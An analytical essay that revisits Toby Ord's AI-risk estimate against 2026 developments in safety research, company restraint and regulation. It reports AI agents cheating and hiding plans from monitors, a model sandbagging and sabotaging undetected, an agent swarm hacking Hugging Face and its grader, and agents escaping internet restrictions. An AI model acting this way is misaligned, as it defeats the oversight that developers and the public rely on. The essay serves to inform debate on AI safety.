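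Ord's 2020 advice was against slowing technology in general, which is compatible with his support for a moratorium on superintelligence alone. Such a ban would leave people free to use most other AI. In the 2026 interview, he recalled that about 15 years earlier he had thought there should perhaps be a moratorium on recursive self-improvement, but felt that nobody would seriously discuss banning something that nobody could do. He seems to have changed his mind more about what is politically possible than about what would be safe.

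Wiblin raised several ways a moratorium could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide that the fears had been exaggerated and refuse to support another one when it was needed. Chip factories would keep working during the ban, so AI could advance suddenly when it ended, with many companies just below the limit and ready to race. Ord accepted that this could happen, but he thought a ban might equally become easier to keep as people got used to it and investors put their money elsewhere. Governments could also restrict ASML, possibly the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Wiblin said that would be difficult, at least for now.

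### An agreement that both sides could check

A moratorium would need the support of both the United States and China. Ord thought they could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, although an early deal on recursive self-improvement might be harder. He expected AI to become so obviously powerful that leaders would no longer need abstract arguments to see the danger. He compared this to Covid, telling 80,000 Hours that studying the figures closely in early 2020 had put him only about two weeks ahead of everybody else. He cancelled his American book tour before the reason was obvious, and two weeks later anyone would have done the same.

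Ord had drawn a gloomier lesson from Covid in his 2024 talk. People united against the disease at first, he said, but within months they had split along the usual national and political lines. If AI follows the same pattern, a frightening event might give governments only a short time to sign a treaty.

Ord also seems more confident than he was in 2020 that people will recognise the danger. He had told Koehler that the arguments would probably stay uncertain and that the least worried developers would go ahead. The two views are compatible if it becomes obvious how powerful an AI system is but not whether anyone can control it. Two governments could agree that a system could take over the world, and one could still believe its own engineers had made it safe.

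Some American strategists would rather build superintelligence first and use it to disarm China. Ord argued that this ignores China's best reply. If China believed its nuclear weapons were about to become worthless, it would have a strong reason to threaten to use them before that happened. He compared this with Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, which gave the Soviet Union a similar reason to strike early. His argument works only if China can see the breakthrough coming, but American strategists have discussed the plan openly, and he had heard of five Chinese translations of one essay about it.

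The hardest part would be checking that both sides kept their word. Ord thought that people who called such checks impossible had often spent less than a day on the problem. During the Cold War, he said, the superpowers destroyed bombers by sawing them in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. He suggested that the United States and China could each bring a million AI chips to Geneva, check that the other's worked, and destroy them all. Or they could give the chips to an international organisation for humanitarian work. Neither country would need to know how many chips the other had.

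The exchange would prove that both countries had given up a million chips, but it would not show what they were doing with the rest. A ban on superintelligence would need some way to inspect those too. Ord mentioned chips that report their own location and stop working if somebody blocks the signal. His ideas give engineers and diplomats a starting point, but neither government could rely on them yet.

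### Winning the moral argument

Ord hoped that people could prevent some dangerous research without inspectors if they came to think of it as wrong. His main example was research that would make AI reasoning unreadable. Many current models work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer, and researchers can check this "chain of thought" for signs of deception or bad intentions. Ord told 80,000 Hours that people would have thought this impossible 10 or 20 years earlier. He said developers might give up readable reasoning to save perhaps half the computation, even though they find other savings of that size every few months.

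Ord thought that anyone who made AI reasoning unreadable and gained a substantial advantage from it might have done the worst research in history. Many people at AI companies already find the idea of making it unreadable distasteful, and he expected the norm against doing so to get stronger the longer it lasted. This happened with nuclear weapons after 1945, as countries fought major wars without using them and leaders came to see their use as taboo. Companies could strengthen the norm on AI reasoning with written standards and formal agreements. A company might promise only not to be the first to break it, and Wiblin suggested protecting employees who report violations.

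Ord also pointed to human cloning and attempts to breed superior people. Intellectuals around 1900 widely expected people to redesign later generations once they knew how. Scientists have since gained much of that ability, but hardly anybody wants to use it.

AI is a harder case than cloning. The norm against cloning can survive if one scientist breaks it, because one cloned child gives nobody else much reason to make another. But a company that hid its models' reasoning and pulled ahead would pressure all its competitors to follow, and Wiblin worried that a single rogue researcher could start this by showing that the method works. Ord's plan is most promising while the forbidden method offers little advantage and nobody has perfected it. He did not claim that a norm would be enough for superintelligence itself, which would be enormously valuable to whoever controlled it.

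Wiblin said that Ord's distinctive habit in recent years had been to ask what happens if society recognises the threat and isn't stupid about it. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate makes the same assumption. By 2026 Ord had added a ban, a treaty and a taboo to the alignment research he stressed in 2020. These could reduce the risk by stopping people from building the most dangerous systems, while alignment research aims to make those systems safer.

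### An old estimate and a new date

Ord seems not to have published a new figure for the risk from AI, but his 2026 forecast is hard to reconcile with how he reached his 10% estimate. In 2020 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, which put his median date around 2100. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, so its chance of arriving this century must be well over 50%. His 80% range implies that the chance approaches 90% over the next hundred years. About 85% for the century would fit both the median and the range.

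The table shows how the rest of his calculation changes, first if the total risk is still 10% and then if the conditional risk is still 20%.

| Chance that the AI arrives | Conditional risk if the total stays at 10% | Total risk if the conditional risk stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in 2020 | 20% | 10% |
| 70% | 14% | 14% |
| 85% | 12% | 17% |
| 90% | 11% | 18% |

So either Ord now thinks advanced AI would be much less dangerous if it arrived, or his total should have gone up. An earlier arrival makes the first possibility harder to believe, because people have less time to prepare. The good luck with language models would have to offset the lost time and the racing, and still cut the conditional risk by about two-fifths.

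However, transformative AI is a higher bar than the AGI of his 2020 estimate. A takeover requires a system capable of one, so nearly all the risk he describes should come from futures with transformative AI. If only four-fifths of the AGI futures he imagined in 2020 would have reached that level, transformative AI had a 40% chance, and a total risk of 10% implied a 25% risk if it arrived. To keep the total at 10% today, that 25% would have to fall to about 12%, so the stricter definition makes the tension worse.

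The word "AGI" has become less useful. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he wouldn't apply it to the models of July 2026, which couldn't run a café profitably, but that it wouldn't be unreasonable for someone else to. If AGI has already arrived, the first half of his calculation is 100% and the conditional risk is 10%.

Ord may not have redone the calculation. More than two years before he gave 80,000 Hours the 2038 date, he said his figures hadn't changed much, and in between he said he wasn't sure about AI. That uncertainty would fit a conditional risk somewhat below 20% and a total somewhat above 10%. With an 85% chance of transformative AI, for example, a conditional risk of 15% gives a total of about 13%, which Ord would presumably still write as 1 in 10.

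## The response since 2020 compared with the assumption

Whether Ord should change the 20% in his calculation depends partly on how people have responded to AI since he wrote the book. He had already counted on "substantial efforts", so greater effort since 2020 wouldn't by itself lower his estimate. AI has also become far more capable, and safety work that would have been more than enough for the game-playing programs of 2019 may be far too little for systems that can break into well-protected computers.

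### People and money

Ord said in 2020 that dozens of people were working on AI alignment. By 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The number of technical researchers had grown by about 21% a year, which implies there were about 230 in 2020.

That count is higher than "dozens", probably because it includes technical safety work that Ord would not have called alignment. It also uses each organisation's present staff numbers for every year since it opened, which makes the field look too large in earlier years and its growth too slow. For 2015 it gives about 50 researchers, but someone who was around then remembers at most 30.

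| | Around 2020 | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety researchers | about 230 | about 600 (2025) | 2.6 times |
| Money for reducing the worst risks from AI | about $50 million | $110–130 million (2024, philanthropy only) | 2.2 to 2.6 times |
| OpenAI's whole staff | about 300 (2021) | about 3,000 (2025) | 10 times |

The 2024 funding figure excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so total spending has grown by more than the table shows.

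Whether this beats business as usual depends on what "usual" means. Safety research is clearly larger than it was. But if research on making AI more capable has grown by 35% a year, a rough guess from staff numbers and published papers, it would have reached 4.5 times its 2020 size by 2025, and the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would have fallen by about two-fifths. In that case, if "usual" means a constant share of AI research, the response has been weaker than business as usual. If there were instead only about 60 safety researchers in 2020, as "dozens" suggests, their number has grown tenfold and their share has more than doubled. The 2020 figures are too poor to show which is right.

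Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026 (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). That is nearly 700 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. Anthropic will spend some of the money on safety, and even 1% would be nearly seven times that philanthropic total, so the company's choices now matter more than what donors do.

Companies can also move people into safety work quickly. UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have left capabilities work for safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others are following. Those 100 alone equal about a sixth of the world's technical safety researchers in the 2025 count, although many will be securing computers rather than studying alignment. If AGI arrives early, transfers like this could partly make up for the field's lack of time to grow. But engineers who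 change teams in a hurry won't have the experience of people who have studied the problem for ten years.

### Alignment research done by AI

The number of researchers may matter less if AI can do some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether it can in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August. They assigned agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten bad habits out of other AI models. The habits included deception, seeking power, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

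Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how well it worked. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as using the test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program measured how much of the remaining problem it had removed:

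share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of its gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. Closing 80% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 20% on the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. If a model makes no progress on one benchmark, the combined score is zero regardless of the other result.

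Anthropic says the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly kept working in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the ideas of six experienced researchers closed 20%. The agents' lead is less impressive than it first looks, because their best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. The 28 researchers in the study also had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and improve their proposals, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They think people should choose the benchmarks and refine whatever the agents find.

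The agents' clearest advantage is cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, the $50 million spent on reducing AI risk in 2020 would pay for more than 6,000 working years of agent time, not counting the chips needed for the experiments.

Another test was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its normal alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for those who hope each generation of AI can help align the next. However, the two models were almost equally capable (they scored 156 and 158 on a general index of AI ability), so the test provides little evidence about aligning a much more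 powerful successor.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the monitor relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this may not work with future models.

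All of this research concerned problems that somebody already knew how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research concerns problems that nobody yet knows how to measure. Even if no agent sabotages the work, agents may produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly be confident that they had aligned the next system. Chen and colleagues largely accept this argument, though it has not been shown by experiment. They add that the hardest failures may appear only when agents work for days, which makes each experiment slow, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability even with plenty of automated help.

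Ord's 2020 estimate depends mainly on the possibility that an AI system will hide its intentions until nobody can stop it, and no benchmark exists for that. The Anthropic study is good evidence that safety research is becoming cheaper, but much weaker evidence that this research is solving the problem Ord had in mind.

### Reasoning that is harder to check

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that researchers had lost some of their ability to see what the company's newest model was thinking. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors.

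Astra was also better than Sol at controlling what it writes while it reasons. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model with this control can also write harmless-looking reasoning for a harmful plan, so the higher score, which Forkast presents as an improvement, is one only for somebody who wants the model to reason in a particular style.

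OpenAI also reported that Astra stayed within its authorised limits more reliably than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which people had told the model to hide. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding a second line of reasoning in innocent-looking text.

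But the good news depends partly on tests that Astra has become better at evading. Half as many flags could mean that the model misbehaves half as often, or that monitors miss more of what it does. OpenAI's other evaluations support the first explanation but can't rule out the second. The second would be especially serious in Ord's scenario, because the most dangerous system there is the one that looks safe.

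Ord called for a norm against making AI reasoning unreadable two months before Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had built Astra with looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so let a model do more of its work without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, told its chief scientist that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. One of the leading AI companies has therefore already put the norm Ord wanted under strain.

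### What AI companies have done

In 2020 the best-known promise of restraint by an AI company was in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI first, but it set no level of danger at which it would stop its own work. Anthropic later promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure, which Ord had expected to push developers into taking risks.

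Five months later, in July, there was a near miss of the kind Ord had thought might alert people to the danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the agents as behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them.

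Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Amodei worries about what a more capable swarm would do with the same motives. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. That is very close to the first step of the takeover route Ord sketched in 2020, when it was a thought experiment.

The attack also showed how little OpenAI had been monitoring its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the company had trained models for months while they shared what amounted to a message board, and discovered the board only after the attack. Anthropic's oversight also fell short. Its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and the company admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.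 However, it found that the biased reasoning it was studying had become less common in its newer models.

The companies then took several steps that required some sacrifice. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of its frontier training in August and began to monitor its models much more closely, while Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time. The extra 20% is expensive, but it would sacrifice little capability. On the scaling figures Ord gave 80,000 Hours, a developer that diverted a sixth of its training compute to monitoring would raise its model's error by only about 1%.

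On 12 September Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators lasting access like employees have, agree limits on the pace of AI, and support coordination between governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development within nine hours of the proposal. Later that month another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

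In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but by the end of November it too was delaying training, without having promised to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced steps towards five principles he wanted Congress to make law. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved the main training of its next model from November to January, and will wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the capabilities of the next one.

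The six-week delay is small compared with what Amodei says would help. In September he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gave alignment research "even an extra year or two". Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and UA.News reports that smaller experiments continue during the delay. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. His reason for not doing more alone is that, he says, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

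The companies kept selling new models. Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that Anthropic released its newest frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month as the delay. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that outside evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access they were offered, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

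The people whose job is to raise concerns have struggled at OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't particularly worried about existential risk. He complained that OpenAI took too little care over more ordinary dangers.

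At about the same time, OpenAI fired three other safety employees, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They say the company punished them for speaking out or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The fired employees warn that their former colleagues are now more afraid to speak up. If so, the company will learn about its next problem later than it should.

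### What governments have done

By 2020 governments had published AI strategies and ethical guidelines, but no major power had binding safety rules for the most capable models. The activity that impressed Ord in 2023 has only partly lasted. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. His administration later renamed the American safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute. Both bodies survived but now put more emphasis on security, and the American one also puts more emphasis on helping industry.

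The firmest rules are in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, including with fines. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce serious risks. In the United States, California passed SB 53 in September 2025, which makes large developers publish their safety plans. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls this fairly light legislation and points out that it came almost three years after ChatGPT launched. Even then, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

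At that speed, legislators could pass about four such laws in sequence before 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. If powerful AI was one or two years away, as Amodei estimated, they wouldn't have finished one. Amodei has written that early government action is "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but can't be enforced in court. The United States also agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Ord had used the direct line set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of people learning from a near miss. The AI channel is a similar precaution, though reporting incidents doesn't prevent them.

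American law may change soon. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, after an election in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI. Democratic leaders want a bill, although the White House may resist it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or release of dangerous models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have taken a similar position, calling for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" (*‘Beyond our control’*, The Business Times).

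Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* contrasts their proposal with Amodei's refusal to support a full pause. The bill resembles the moratorium Ord now favours, except that he would let later generations lift it.

When Ord hoped in 2020 that worried experts would alert everybody else, he didn't foresee that many of the best-informed people would be working for companies that would profit from badly designed rules. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning an attempt by an established company to shape the rules in its own favour. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is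 unlikely*, thinks this lack of trust is the main obstacle, since it extends to safety advocates from inside the industry. The suspicion is reasonable, but a true warning from an AI company may therefore do less good than the same warning from somebody with nothing to gain.

### The case that people are doing more than Ord assumed

The attempts to slow AI down are probably the best evidence that the response has exceeded Ord's assumption. In 2020 he did not recommend trying. Six years later, leading AI companies have endorsed slowing down, two of them have delayed their own work, and members of Congress have proposed to ban the technology he fears most. Ord can't have given much weight to such efforts in his 2020 estimate.

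Ord's expectation seemed to depend on weaker systems misbehaving openly first, and they have now done so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into real computers in large numbers but caused no lasting harm. Investigators could read the agents' messages afterwards, and companies responded within weeks. The accident was a very useful warning, and it came decades before 2100, the approximate date by which Ord originally gave even odds of AGI.

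Research may also be about to speed up. Ord was thinking of human researchers, whose number can grow only so fast. If AI agents that cost $4 an hour can do even part of the work, total effort could rise much further than he had reason to expect. Amodei adds that the work has become more useful. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because studying the models of that time to understand dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to understand human psychology, whereas researchers can learn a lot from today's models.

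### The case that people are doing less

The opposite case starts with the fact that companies have delayed rather than stopped. All the delays so far have lasted weeks or months, and the companies that chose them can end them. None would restrain the least cautious developer, the one Ord worried about. Mowshowitz observes that Google and Meta may have become more competitive with their latest models just as OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing down. If so, part of the delays' effect may have been to change who is ahead.

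Learning from near misses has also gone badly so far. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and on 20 September an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions. The repeated failure resembles that of the British laboratory that leaked the same virus twice in 2007. OpenAI caught the second escape and stopped the affected run, so its monitoring had improved, but its containment still failed.

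The growth in safety staff and funding looks modest given that there was almost none of either when Ord wrote his book. Philanthropists gave no more than $130 million in 2024, and most of the other work depends on companies that can cut it when competition gets worse. Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, so about a third of the time between the book and that date has passed.

Some of these complaints, though, are about what safety requires rather than what Ord assumed. He expected governments to act late and spend too little, so a voluntary accord, stalled legislation and a light state law are not disappointing by his standard, even if they would be by Casar's. To show that the response has fallen short of the assumption, a critic needs evidence that people have done worse than Ord expected. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause isn't such evidence, because the promise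 didn't exist in 2020. The possible fall in safety's share of AI research would count, if the lower estimates of safety research's growth are right.

### Why neither case can be proved

Ord did not specify a budget, number of researchers, law or date that would count as the response he assumed. One reader could take "substantial efforts" to mean a thousand full-time workers, some transparency laws and public concern by the 2030s, all of which existed by 2026. Another could take it to mean tens of thousands of researchers and an international body that can inspect every large developer, and conclude that people have barely begun. These readers would agree on every fact since 2020 and differ only on what the phrase means. Ord might remember which reading is closer to what he had in mind, but he was making a rough overall judgment and may never have chosen between them.

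Another difficulty, which better records wouldn't remove, is that danger and concern have the same causes. The Hugging Face attack made companies and governments more careful because it showed that AI was more dangerous than they had thought. Similarly, patients who receive a lot of medicine often do worse than patients who receive little, because doctors give more medicine to sicker people. This doesn't show that the medicine is harmful, or that a patient with a large prescription is safer than a healthy person with none.

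The invented example from earlier, with its strong, moderate and weak responses, shows how the two effects can cancel. Suppose that the events of 2026 raise the chance of a strong response from 30% to 50% and cut the chance of a weak one from 20% to 10%. With the old levels of danger, the conditional risk falls from 20% to about 16%. But suppose they also show that AGI would be a quarter more dangerous after any given response. The conditional risk is then:

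0.5 × 12.5% + 0.4 × 22.5% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 20%

A forecaster could cite the same attack to lower the estimate, if they noticed only the better response, or to raise it to 25%, if they noticed only the danger.

The most informative events are those in which danger and concern did not rise together. Amodei says that no security incident caused Anthropic's six-week delay, so the delay is some evidence that a company will hold back before it has to, although he announced it only a few months after a very public scare. OpenAI's release of Astra is evidence in the other direction. OpenAI found before the release that it could no longer monitor the model's reasoning as well as before, said so openly, added more monitoring, and released the model anyway.
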